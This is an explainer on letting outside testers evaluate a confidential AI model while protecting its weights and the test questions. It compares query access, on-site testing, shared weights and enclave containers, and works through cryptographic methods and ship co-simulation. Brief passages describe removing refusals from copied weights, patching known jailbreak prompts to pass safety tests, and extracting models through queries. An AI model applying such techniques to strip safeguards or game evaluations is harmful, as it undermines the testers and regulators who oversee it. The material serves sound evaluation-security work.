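# Letting outsiders test a confidential AI model: queries, on-site testing, shared weights and encrypted containers

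## The parties, their secrets and the four ways to share a model

Companies that train AI models usually keep them confidential, but outsiders often have good reason to test them: a customer before a purchase, a regulator before an approval, or a research group checking a published claim. Public disclosure does not solve this problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that many details relevant to a system's safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also point out that companies in other industries give outsiders confidential access under agreed terms. They open their books to financial auditors and prospective buyers, and their networks to penetration testers (specialists who try to break in at the company's request). Sharing an AI model carries an added risk, because a dishonest tester who has had the whole model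 on a disk can take the product itself, not just facts about the company.

### Two examples

A ship's collision-avoidance system is software that tracks the positions and speeds of nearby vessels and decides when to turn or slow down. Its maker wants to sell it but would rather not reveal how it works to the outside laboratory that has to judge it. DNV, a Norwegian classification society (a body that certifies ships), does this kind of assessment. In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues, all DNV staff, treat simulation as an important source of evidence that such systems are safe and reliable. DNV's *Proving the case for simulation-based testing* explains that real-life trials alone cannot provide enough assurance. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus,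 Tràn and colleagues (2026) test a collision-avoidance system in simulated encounters and note that owners sometimes conceal their systems on purpose to protect proprietary information.

Demand for such tests will probably grow. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code is voluntary from 1 July 2026, and the agency expects a binding version to enter into force on 1 January 2032. The code, as given in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), calls for "detailed simulation" among the tests and says software should be "auditable", but neither clause settles whether an auditor may inspect the software's internals.

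The other example is a large language model tested by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023 that examines leading models before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to compel access and depends on the companies' goodwill. That goodwill looked uncertain in the autumn of 2026. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies would keep new models from the institute. In October, Butcher (2026) relayed reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. The institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026)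 that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

So the owner of the language model largely sets the terms, and may refuse any test if the arrangement makes it nervous. The maker of ship equipment is less able to refuse, because DNV expects certification of highly automated vessels to require showing that they can handle complex operations safely.

### What a trained model consists of

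A trained model has an architecture and weights. The architecture specifies which operations the computer performs on an input, and in what order. The weights are the numbers used in those operations, and training adjusts them until the outputs come out right. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) write M for the architecture, w for the weights and x for an input, so the output is M(w, x).

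As a toy example, let x be two numbers that describe another vessel, and let M be the rule "multiply each number by its weight, add the results, and turn if the sum is above zero". With weights 0.9 and −0.4 and the input (1, 2), the sum is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and the ship turns. With the same rule and input but weights 0.3 and −0.4, the sum is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and the ship holds its course. A large language model does similar arithmetic with billions of weights, in many layers, to produce each fragment of a word.

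The research organisation RAND describes weights as the learnable parameters that "encode the core capabilities" of a model. Anyone who has the file of weights and knows M can compute M(w, x) for every x, exactly as the owner can. The owner cannot recall a copied file, and its new holder can train the model further, for instance until it stops refusing harmful requests. For many language models, the architecture is a smaller secret than the weights, since their designs often stay close to published ones. For a ship's controller, the design may be the bigger secret, because much of the value can lie in hand-written logic, and some collision-avoidance systems contain no trained network at all. This changes what the maker has to protect, but the laboratory's problem stays much the same.

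### Owner, tester and host

A test involves three roles. The owner trained the model or holds the rights to it. The tester is the outsider who examines it. The host operates the machines that run the model, and may be the owner, the tester or somebody else, such as a cloud company.

The owner wants to hide the model's weights, architecture and training data. The training data would help a rival build the same model, and it can include personal or licensed material. Some tests directly threaten its secrecy. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists methods that try to work out from a model's outputs whether a particular record was in its training set.

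The tester also has a secret, the test questions. If the owner gets them, it can train the model on them, and the score then measures memorization. A benchmark (a standard test set) pairs inputs x₁ … xₜ with correct answers l₁ … lₜ, and the model's accuracy is the number of inputs for which M(w, xᵢ) = lᵢ, divided by t. Computing the accuracy therefore requires combining the owner's secret weights, w, with the tester's secret questions and answers.

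Testers can easily reveal their questions to a model's owner just by querying the model. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey of research papers in which 42% of the papers may have passed test data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way, about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. The survey counted data that researchers sent without any guarantee against its use in training, so it does not show how much of the data OpenAI trained on. In *How to Prevent Cheating in AI Tests*, Millet describes a narrower trick, in which the owner patches the exact prompts that once got past a model's safeguards. The same prompts work again after translation or a little added noise. Millet gives no measurements and writes for Mithril Security, a company that builds products to address this problem, so the claim needs some caution. The article also raises a concern that is harder to dismiss, that a tester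 who queries a model on someone else's machine cannot tell which version is answering or whether customers will get that version.

### The four ways

Two questions sort the possible arrangements: who runs the machine, and what leaves the owner's hands.

In the simplest arrangement, the owner runs the model and answers queries, and only the answers leave. For a language model, the tester sends prompts. For a model that steers a machine, the tester more often connects a simulator through co-simulation, in which several separately built simulators run together and exchange only inputs and outputs at set time steps. A project on a Norwegian fishing vessel used this setup, with the control system in its vendor's cloud and the simulated ship in DNV's. If the tester's simulator starts the connection, the owner has to open a port in its firewall. Gil, Baş and colleagues (2025), in *FMI-Based Distributed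 Co-Simulation with Enhanced Security and Intellectual Property Safeguards*, report that IT departments are often unwilling to do this. Their tool instead has the owner's machine connect to an empty stand-in for the model on the tester's side, which passes messages back and forth.

On-site testing also leaves the owner in charge of the machine, but the tester or the tester's code comes to it, and only the findings leave. Proposals to test a model on "the host's premises" usually mean this arrangement, with the owner as host. For example, Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Some owners may build networks suited to on-site testing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI developers, calls for keeping the weights on isolated networks that let approved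 code and queries in and limit how much data can flow out. The limit helps protect the weights because those of a large model take up far more data than an answer. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site testing to any remote method, though they expect governments to resist visits by foreign evaluators because governments may suspect them of espionage.

A tester who wants to host the model can receive it in two ways. The owner can share the weights, which gives the tester the entire model, or provide an encrypted container, a package that unlocks the model only inside an environment the owner has approved. That environment is normally an enclave, an area of memory that the processor shields from the machine's operator. The hardware issues a signed statement, called an attestation, of which code is running there.

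Engineers often compile a model into machine code and ship it as a Functional Mock-up Unit (FMU), a standard package for simulation models. This hides the algorithm from a casual user but offers much less protection than an encrypted container. The processor has to read the code, so a determined host can read it too. Sending a tester a plain FMU is closer to handing over the model than to sealing it. DNV's *Simulation Trust Center collaboration platform* reduces this risk by adding a third party. Suppliers upload compiled models to DNV's cloud and share access "instead of sharing a copy". The tester can then only query the model, but the owner has in effect given it to DNV and must trust DNV with it.

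### Outputs-only and white-box access

Who holds the model is separate from how much of it the tester can see. With outputs-only, or black-box, access, the tester sends inputs and sees only the answers. With white-box access, the tester can read or use the weights and the internal computations, including activations, the intermediate numbers between input and output, and gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if a given weight or input changed slightly. In the toy ship, an outputs-only tester sees only "turn", while a white-box tester also sees that the sum was 0.1, and so how close the ship came to holding its course.

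Tlaie and Farrell place two levels between black-box and white-box access. Grey-box access exposes some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind an answer. "De facto white-box" access matters most to a cautious owner, because the tester can run any process on the model, including inspecting its internals, without copying its parameters. On-site testing can offer this. A container can too, in principle, if the owner allows the tester's analysis code to run inside it.

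According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the access outside evaluators currently get is often limited, which makes their work less rigorous and harder to trust.

### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. It protects weights stored on a disk, so a thief who takes the disk without the key can't read them. It also protects weights in transit between machines, which the standard web protocol TLS does well. Rajore and colleagues use TLS in their own testing platform. Both uses are routine because nobody needs to calculate with the weights while they are encrypted.

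A model is hardest to protect while it is in use. To work out 0.9 × 1 − 0.4 × 2, a processor needs 0.9 and −0.4, because ordinary arithmetic on their encrypted forms gives a meaningless result. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists inference, which means running a model to get answers, among the operations that require direct access to the weights, along with training and the study of the model's internals. An ordinary host must therefore decrypt the model into memory before it can answer a question, and whoever controls the machine can then take it. Gil and colleagues list two tools for doing so, debuggers, which step through a running program, and memory dumps, which save everything the machine holds in memory. Sending an encrypted file and then the key therefore protects the model only in transit.

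Two cryptographic methods could avoid the need to trust a chipmaker, but both have drawbacks. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data, but Tlaie and Farrell judge it far from ready for modern language models. Secure multi-party computation splits the work between owner and tester so that neither sees the other's data, though both must know the model's architecture. Rajore and colleagues measured it on Llama2-7B, a small language model with seven billion weights. Each test item took 12.3 seconds, compared with 0.053 seconds without this protection, and the two sides exchanged roughly 39 gigabytes per item. A laboratory might accept that for a few hundred questions, but it is hardly practical for a long examination of a much larger model. Encrypted containers therefore rely on enclaves, which require trust in the chipmaker.

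| Way of sharing | What the tester sees | What the owner risks | Whom each must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Inputs and outputs, sometimes probabilities | Model extraction: a tester rebuilds part of the model from its answers | The tester trusts the owner to leave the questions alone and to run the real model; the owner needs little trust if it limits queries |
| On-site testing | Whatever the owner permits, up to full internals | A visitor, or visiting code, carries secrets out | The tester trusts the owner's machines with its questions; the owner trusts the visitors and its own exit checks |
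| Weights | Everything | Permanent loss of control over a complete copy | The owner trusts the tester's honesty and its security; the tester trusts that the copy matches the model in service |
| Encrypted container | Outputs, plus any inspection the container allows | A break in the protection exposes the whole model | Both trust the chip maker and the code inside the container |

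## Proofs: what "no leak" can and cannot mean

During a test, the tester may receive encrypted files, network messages and attestations as well as the model's answers. Cryptographers usually judge the secrecy of such a scheme by asking whether a program given only the answers could fabricate everything else the tester receives. If it could, the other material reveals nothing about the model beyond what the answers reveal. Cryptographers call such a program a simulator, and a proof of secrecy consists largely of building one.

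### The secrecy game in MLCapsule

*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to an encrypted container that runs an owner's model in an enclave on the customer's computer. It defines secrecy as a game between a challenger, who plays the owner, and an adversary, who plays a dishonest customer or tester.

1. The challenger trains a model and shows the adversary its architecture, but not its weights.
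2. The adversary asks for the model. The request has to include an attestation from an enclave and an encryption key generated inside it.
3. The challenger secretly chooses a real or a simulated game. In the real game, the adversary receives the weights, encrypted with that key. In the simulated game, the adversary receives a substitute from a simulator that has never seen the weights.
4. The adversary submits inputs. In the real game the container computes the answers, and in the simulated game the simulator gets them by querying the model.
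5. The adversary guesses which game it was.

The scheme keeps the model secret if, for every efficient adversary, the difference |Pr(guess "real" in the real game) − Pr(guess "real" in the simulated game)| is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n as the key length n grows.

The proof turns the real game into the simulated one through small changes, none of which the adversary can notice. First, the challenger aborts if the adversary presents a valid attestation without having run the owner's program in an enclave. This almost never happens, because it would require forging the hardware's signature. Next, the challenger answers inputs directly from the model instead of through the container, which leaves the answers unchanged. The encrypted weights no longer affect the answers, so the challenger replaces them with an encryption of zero. An adversary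 who noticed this change would have broken the encryption. The adversary now holds an encrypted zero and a list of answers, exactly as in the simulated game.

The proof assumes an idealised enclave, in which nobody can forge an attestation, the machine's operator cannot see into the enclave's memory, and there are no side channels. Real processors can leak secrets through side channels, such as the pattern in which a program reads memory. Hanzlik and colleagues built their prototype on Intel's SGX enclaves, but in the same paper they warned against using the then-current generation because a new attack had compromised the whole system. SGX also lets an operator restore an enclave's older saved state. MLCapsule enforces its limit on each customer's queries with a count stored in that state, so it needs extra protection against such resets.

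The game also gives the adversary somewhat less power than a real host would have. The adversary chooses the inputs but always runs them through the package the owner sent, while a real host could alter the encrypted weights and watch how the answers change. The theorem requires only a basic kind of encryption, which does not rule out such tampering, so a careful builder would choose a stronger kind that detects it.

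MLCapsule lets customers inspect the code that handles their data, and treats the architecture as public. An owner whose design is secret, like the maker of a ship's controller, can't offer that. *Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) addresses a similar problem for services that train models on customers' data. The provider's secret code runs in a sandbox, a program that controls everything the code can send out, and the sandbox runs in an enclave. Customers can check the sandbox, which is public, but never see the provider's code or the model's structure. The same arrangement could keep a tester's questions safe from an owner's hidden program, as long as both sides trust the sandbox and the chip.

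### What the answers give away

No proof of this kind limits what a tester can learn from the answers themselves. Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by its own secret weight and returns the sum. The queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) return the first and second weights, which give the tester the whole model. The scheme has still leaked nothing in the formal sense, because the simulator had those answers too. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge this and say that any attempt to bound the leakage from queries would have to rest on empirical data.

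Folkerts and Tsoutsos, in *Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs*, demonstrated the problem on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In their setup, the user runs most of the model, but the owner withholds one attention head, a component that relates the words of a text to one another. The owner's server runs this component on encrypted inputs and returns encrypted results. Without breaking the encryption, they sent the server random inputs and trained a replacement for the missing component on the replies. A thousand queries were enough for a close copy, and fifty thousand improved it only slightly.

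This was an easy target because each reply contained 512 numbers from deep inside the model. A ship's controller that answers only "turn" or "hold course" reveals far less per query. The owner can therefore reduce the leak by returning coarser or fewer answers, but the proof doesn't show how coarse or how few they should be.

### Two-party computation

Two-party computation is secure multi-party computation with just an owner and a tester. A common method splits every secret number into random-looking shares.

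Suppose the owner has a weight of 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The owner picks 60 at random, keeps it, and gives the tester 48. The two numbers add up to 108, which is 7 modulo 101. The tester learns nothing about the weight from the 48, because it could be part of any weight from 0 to 100, depending on which number the owner kept.

If the input is a public 3, each side multiplies its own share by 3. The owner gets 180, which reduces to 79, and the tester gets 144, which reduces to 43. These add up to 122, or 21 modulo 101, which is 7 × 3. The tester can now divide 21 by 3 and recover the weight, a kind of leak that such proofs do not cover. In a real network, the parties keep the intermediate results in shares and combine only the final output, which is much harder to work back from.

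When the input is secret too, multiplication takes more work. Suppose the tester splits the 3 into 20 and 84. The product (60 + 48) × (20 + 84) includes 60 × 84 and 48 × 20, each of which combines a number from one party with a number from the other. A common solution uses two random numbers and their product, prepared in advance, such as a = 5, b = 9 and c = 45, which the parties hold only as shares. They tell each other the differences 7 − a = 2 and 3 − b = −6, which reveal nothing secret because neither party knows a or b. The answer is then c + 2b − 6a + 2 × (−6) = 45 + 18 − 30 − 12 = 21, and each party can work out its part from its own shares. Every such multiplication uses up one prepared set and requires the parties to exchange messages.

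Comparisons require an even longer exchange between the parties. A rule such as "turn if the sum is above zero" depends on the sign of the total, which neither share reveals. A network has many such steps, so the traffic adds up, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) identifies communication as a large part of the overhead.

### Testing a chest X-ray model by two-party computation

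Soin, Bhatu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, tried the method on a realistic task. A hospital wants to know whether a vendor's model works on its own patients, but can't easily release the images, and the vendor won't release the weights. The researchers used 1,149 images from seven sites in the United States and India to test a network with 7 million weights that looks for signs of disease in chest X-rays.

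Their tool, CrypTFlow2, turned the model's architecture, without its weights, into two programs. The vendor's program read the weights, the hospital's program read an image, and the two computed the diagnosis together over a network. Each ran on an ordinary virtual machine with four processor cores.

Processing one image with the protection took 900 seconds and used 60 gigabytes of traffic. Without it, an image took about 0.3 seconds, roughly 3,000 times less. Processing all 1,149 images in sequence would take about twelve days and use 69 terabytes, although a tester could rent many machines and run them in parallel. Soin and colleagues argue that 15 minutes an image is still quick compared with the weeks or months that legal agreements on data sharing can take.

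The protection had little effect on accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random one without it. The average was 0.89 on the American images and 0.90 on the Indian ones, with or without the protection. The largest gap for any single diagnosis was 0.02, for enlarged hearts, and the researchers found no significant difference between the protected and unprotected outputs.

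The study is good evidence that the calculation works, but weaker evidence of how long it would take in practice. The "vendor" and the "hospital" were two virtual machines connected by a fast link with a delay of only 0.3 milliseconds. Real organisations on different continents would wait much longer for each exchange of messages.

Testing language models this way has since become feasible, though it is still slow. Rajore and colleagues needed 12.3 seconds per item on Llama2-7B, which was already much faster than the X-ray test. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports about 3 seconds for BERT-large, a much smaller language model, on a text of 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) with one graphics processor (GPU) per party, about a quarter less time than the earlier system Sigma needed. The 3 seconds exclude the time needed to prepare large random keys beforehand. A chatbot also has to run once for every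 token it writes, so long answers take much more time.

FuseFSS also assumes that both parties follow the protocol. It does not guarantee that the owner has entered the weights of the model it sells, so a dishonest owner could enter the weights of a safer model.

### Homomorphic encryption

A toy version of homomorphic encryption, far too weak for real use, shows how a calculation on encrypted numbers can work. The tester chooses 1009 as a secret key and hides each number by adding a random multiple of the key. The input 3 becomes 3 + 17 × 1009 = 17,156, and 5 becomes 5 + 23 × 1009 = 23,212. The owner, whose weights are 7 and 2, computes 7 × 17,156 + 2 × 23,212 = 166,516 without knowing the inputs. The tester divides by 1009 and keeps the remainder, 31, which equals 7 × 3 + 2 × 5.

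The toy example also has a leak that the simulator test detects. The answer, 31, doesn't reveal the weights, because it fits several pairs of small weights, including 2 and 5. But the tester knows both encrypted inputs, and 7 and 2 are the only small whole numbers that turn them into the encrypted reply, 166,516. The reply therefore leaks the weights, and no simulator that had only the 31 could have produced it. The owner can fix this by adding a random encryption of zero before replying. In practical schemes, anyone can make one without the key.

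In this arrangement the model stays on the owner's machine, and encryption protects the tester's questions. The tester could instead host the model with encrypted weights, but the results would then be encrypted with the owner's key, so the owner would have to decrypt every answer and could read it.

Most recent work on language models uses a scheme called CKKS, which can add and multiply encrypted numbers. Addition and multiplication alone can't exactly reproduce a network's non-linear steps, such as "turn if the sum is above zero" or the smoother versions in language models. Programmers approximate these steps with polynomials, which can take many multiplications in a row. *TurboFHE* (2026) explains that each multiplication uses up part of a limited budget in the encrypted number, and an operation called bootstrapping restores it. Bootstrapping is slow and adds some error, according to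 *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026).

Researchers have made good progress on this bottleneck. *ENSI* (2025) reports that bootstrapping took 62.3% of the running time in an earlier system, NEXUS, but only 1% in its own, partly because it merges bootstrapping into another step. The 1% figure is for a small model with 700 million weights.

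On a larger model, plain multiplication can now take most of the time. *MOAI* (2026) gives GPU times for each layer of LLaMA-3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model, on a single-token input. The operations it lists take about 24 seconds per layer. Multiplying the encrypted data by the layer's large weight matrices takes about 18 of those seconds, and bootstrapping takes a little over 3. All 32 layers would take roughly 13 minutes per token. A tester could wait that long for a one-token answer to a multiple-choice question, but a 500-token answer would take more than four days at that rate.

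### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs address the risk that the owner swaps in a different model. Before the test, the owner publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights. The code reveals nothing about the weights, and the owner can't in practice find other weights that match it. The owner then runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the result.

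Take the weights 7 and 2 again, with the inputs 3 and 5 and the claimed answer 31. All arithmetic is again modulo 101.

1. The owner picks two random masks, 40 and 62. It sends a commitment to them, and the answer they would give as weights: 3 × 40 + 5 × 62 = 430, or 26.
2. The tester replies with a random challenge, 10.
3. The owner multiplies each weight by 10 and adds its mask. It gets 110, or 9, for the first weight and 82 for the second, and sends both numbers.
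4. The tester computes 3 × 9 + 5 × 82 = 437, or 33, and compares it with 26 + 10 × 31 = 336, which is also 33.

The tester also has to check that 9 and 82 come from the committed weights and masks. *Complete Security and Privacy for AI Inference in Decentralized Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a type of commitment that makes this possible, because anyone can combine such commitments without opening them. An owner who claimed a false answer would pass for only one of the 101 possible challenges. The masks make 9 and 82 look random, so the two numbers reveal nothing about the weights. A simulator could fake the whole conversation by picking the challenge and the replies first and working back to the opening message.

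Real systems use far larger numbers, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing. They usually compute the challenge from the owner's first message with a scrambling function called a hash. The proof is then a file the tester can check without exchanging messages with the owner.

To prove a test score, the owner shows that it knows weights that match the commitment and give the right answer on, say, 870 of 1,000 questions. The owner can keep the individual answers secret and release only the total. A total between 0 and 1,000 contains less than ten bits of information, so almost nothing leaks through the answers. But the tester learns only the score and can't investigate why the model failed on the other 130 questions. The owner also has to read the questions to build the proof, whereas two-party computation would keep them hidden.

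Until recently these proofs were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a method that took 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMA-2-7B. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed a faster system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to produce a proof for the same model and 2.36 seconds to check it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop summary from May, called real-time proofs for leading models "an increasingly plausible prospect in coming years".

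Six months later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which brought that prospect much closer. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions with 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours. FlashProve hides the weights, and each proof takes up about 18.8 megabytes. By default, a proof covers only the one token that follows the text, which suits multiple-choice questions better than essays. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs just to read the input.

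Solberg's own system, Sable, proves longer passages. It took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens of a model with 32 billion weights. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. Sable is therefore unsuitable for secret models, and Solberg recommends it for models whose weights are already public.

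FlashProve and Sable both prove the output of a slightly different model from the one companies normally serve. Ordinary inference rounds numbers in ways that vary from run to run, so both systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Sable's converted model picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For the two models Solberg compared, the converted version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on two common benchmarks. That is close enough for most tests of general ability, but a tester looking for rare failures would want the owner to sell the same converted model that was tested.

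Song proposes to avoid the conversion by checking random samples of the ordinary computation. This gives a weaker guarantee, since at the default settings an owner could do almost half of the computation wrongly and still pass. Song also points out that if an honest owner sometimes fails to produce a proof, and the failures depend on numbers inside the model, the tester can learn something about those numbers from each failure.

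### Why program obfuscation is no easy way out

Program obfuscation aims to scramble the model into a program that anyone can run and nobody can understand, without a special chip or a connection to the owner. Ideally, it would meet the same standard as MLCapsule, so that having the program would reveal no more than querying it. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no general method can achieve this. They constructed programs that output a secret when their input is any program that behaves as they do. Someone who can only send queries has no such program to enter, but anyone with a scrambled copy can run it with its own code as the input.

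Those programs are contrived, so the result doesn't rule out hiding some particular neural network. Cryptographers have also found ways to meet a weaker standard, under which nobody can tell which of two equally long programs with identical behaviour was scrambled. Meeting that standard doesn't by itself guarantee that the weights stay hidden, and the known methods are far too slow for a large model. Even a perfect method would leave the owner with no control over queries, since the tester could copy the program and run it any number of times.

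## Co-simulation experiments: testing a hidden model through its inputs and outputs

A tester can write most questions for a language model in advance, but not the inputs for a ship's controller, because each of the controller's outputs changes its next input. If it turns the ship to starboard, for example, a nearby vessel soon appears at a new bearing. Some mistakes also take time to show. A turn that avoids one vessel may put the ship in front of another ten minutes later. The tester therefore needs a simulation that responds to every command.

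Co-simulation can let outsiders test a controller without seeing how it works. In their survey *Co-simulation*, Gomes, Thule and colleagues (2017) describe each simulator as a black-box mock-up of one part of a system, built by the team responsible for that part. Suppliers can offer mock-ups without revealing how their products work, and buyers can try several competing designs early on.

### How a co-simulation runs

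An FMU is a compressed folder that follows a standard called the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI). According to *Automatic integration of SystemC in the FMI standard for Software-defined Vehicle design* (2025), it contains compiled libraries that run the simulation, and optional extras such as lookup tables and documentation. Another file lists the model's inputs, outputs and parameters. The owner can keep this list short but can't hide it, because the tester needs it to connect the model. Anyone can open the folder, so the owner should also check the extras for confidential material.

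An FMU can also contain a trained neural network. DNV's *Creating Functional Mock-up Unit (FMU) models from machine learning models* gives the example of a network that predicts a wind turbine's power from wind speed and direction. The network has two inputs, two layers of 32 units and one output, with 1,185 weights in total. The engineer saves it in ONNX, an open file format for such models, and writes a short file that matches its inputs and outputs to those of the FMU. DNV's open-source tool MLFMU then builds the FMU. The same steps should work for a network that steers a ship.

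A program called the orchestrator, or master algorithm, runs the co-simulation. It starts each FMU and then repeats three calls:

1. "Set" gives the FMU its inputs.
2. "Step" makes the FMU advance by a certain amount of simulated time, such as 0.1 seconds. The FMU does this alone, with its own solver.
3. "Get" reads the FMU's outputs.

The FMUs exchange data only between steps, at moments called communication points. Sitorus and colleagues write the rule for the exchange as u = Ly, where y is the list of all outputs, u is the list of all inputs, and L is a matrix that records which output feeds which input.

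Suppose two boats are 250 metres apart and approach each other head-on at a combined 10 metres per second. One boat's controller orders a turn when the distance it receives is below 200 metres. The outputs are y = (command, distance), where the controller produces the command and the boat simulator produces the distance. The inputs are u = (what the controller receives, what the boat simulator receives). L has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the controller receives the distance and the boat simulator receives the command.

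With a communication point every 10 seconds, the controller receives a distance of 250 metres at the start and holds its course. At 10 seconds it receives 150 metres and issues a command to turn, but the command stays inside its FMU until the next communication point. The boat simulator receives it at 20 seconds, when the boats are only 50 metres apart. With a communication point every second, the turn would begin at 180 metres. A long step can therefore cause a simulated collision that the real boat would have avoided. Shorter steps prevent this but require the orchestrator to make more calls, which matters a great deal if the model is on a distant machine.

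### Compiled FMUs and proxy FMUs

The owner can hand the tester a compiled FMU that contains the whole model. *FMI Meets SystemC* (2025) calls this the standalone scenario. The tests run at full speed, and the owner doesn't have to take part. But the tester then has a copy, can query it without limit, and may be able to recover the model from the compiled code.

A proxy FMU is the empty stand-in that Gil and colleagues use in place of the model. To the orchestrator it looks like any other FMU. They built their proxies by extending an existing tool called UniFMU. A run goes as follows:

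1. The tester's orchestrator starts the proxy, which opens a port and waits.
2. The owner's machine connects to that port. The owner thus decides when the test begins, and needs no open port of its own.
3. The orchestrator makes its set, step and get calls to the proxy. The proxy sends each one to the owner's machine as a message and passes back the reply.
4. When the run ends, both programs shut down.

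The owner can also put an existing FMU behind the proxy without rebuilding it. If several suppliers take part, each sees only the data going to and from its own model, while the orchestrator has access to every model's inputs and outputs. Gil and colleagues list stronger authentication and better data protection as future work, so an owner who uses the tool over the public internet should add an encrypted connection.

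They timed two demonstrations on four networks. The first made 1,000 rounds of set, step and get calls to a model that did only trivial operations such as adding two numbers. The second simulated a test bench for the nacelles (tower-top housings) of 16-megawatt wind turbines. It used three proxies, one each for the bench's controller, the bench's motor and the turbine's generator, and covered 50 seconds of simulated time in 0.1-second steps.

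| Connection between proxy and model | 1,000 simple steps | Wind-turbine demo, as fast as possible | Wind-turbine demo, in real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired local network | 1.47 s | 3.2 s | 50.2 s |
| Local Wi-Fi | 13.8 s | 20.8 s | 50.3 s |
| Public server, model on an ordinary private network | 52.5 s | 79.5 s | 89.0 s |
| Public server, model on a network with strict IT rules | 63.7 s | 93.7 s | 93.9 s |

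The distant link slowed the simulation but did not affect its accuracy, since the results were the same on all four networks. Nearly all of the delay seems to come from waiting for messages. Through the public server, a simple step took 52 to 64 milliseconds. A step of the wind-turbine demo took 159 to 187 milliseconds, or 53 to 62 milliseconds for each of its three proxies, although the models behind them required much more calculation. If each call waits for its own reply, a tool that combined set, step and get into one message might cut the delay to about a third.

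The delay rules out some tests. A software-only simulation can run slower than real time without causing problems, but one connected to a real motor or rudder can't. The 50-second wind-turbine run was meant to happen in real time, but it took 89 to 94 seconds through the public server. Gil and colleagues recommend a wired local network for such cases, which in practice requires the tester and the owner to be in the same place.

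The length of a software-only test depends mainly on how many steps must run in sequence. Ten million steps take about 4.1 hours at 1.47 milliseconds each, 6.1 days at 52.5 milliseconds and 7.4 days at 63.7 milliseconds. These times include the trivial calculation but not the work of a real model. A fixed set of test encounters needs far fewer steps. A hundred 90-minute encounters with one-second steps would take about eight hours over the faster of the two distant links.

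A proxy keeps the model's code away from the tester, but its replies may still help the tester rebuild the model. The owner can also see which situations the tester is trying.

### Searching for collisions

Even a tester who can run any encounter has to choose which ones to run, because there are far too many combinations of positions, speeds and courses to try them all. Sitorus and colleagues therefore distinguish testing from verification. Verification proves that a system has a property, such as never colliding, for every possible setting and input, while testing checks only a selection of them. A tester who can't see inside the system usually has to settle for falsification, the search for one case in which the property fails.

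Their study uses a kind of falsification called adaptive stress-testing, which other researchers had earlier applied to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. A learning program controls the surroundings of the system under test and earns a higher reward the closer it comes to causing a failure. The standard form searches for the most likely failure. Among runs that end in failure, it looks for the one where the product of the probabilities of the disturbances is highest. For example, three disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.125, so they score higher than a single disturbance with a probability of 0.01.

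Sitorus and colleagues simulated three ships. The ship under test consisted of about ten FMUs, including the hull, rudder, engine, autopilot and collision-avoidance system. The learning program steered the other two. It could give each up to five new waypoints, each changing the ship's direction by at most 30 degrees. It lost reward for abrupt course changes and gained reward for heading towards an interception. The collisions it found therefore involve fairly smooth courses, but nothing shows that they are likely in real traffic, where other ships aren't trying to cause a collision.

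The collision-avoidance system predicts how close each ship will come. If r is the other ship's relative position and v its relative velocity, the closest approach is at time t = −(r · v)/(v · v), and the distance at that time is |r + vt|. A vessel 1,000 metres ahead and 100 metres to the side, closing at 5 metres per second, will be closest after 200 seconds, at a distance of 100 metres. If the time and the distance are both below set limits, the system treats the vessel as a threat. It then picks the most dangerous threat, cuts the throttle to half and turns to starboard by a fixed angle. It can respond to only one ship at a time.

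The learning program received the ships' positions, headings and speeds, and the throttle and rudder commands of the ship under test. It did not receive the collision-avoidance system's risk scores or the identity of the vessel the system had picked as the threat. The program could therefore receive identical data in two situations where the system reacted differently. To compensate, Sitorus and colleagues gave the program a memory of earlier data from the encounter.

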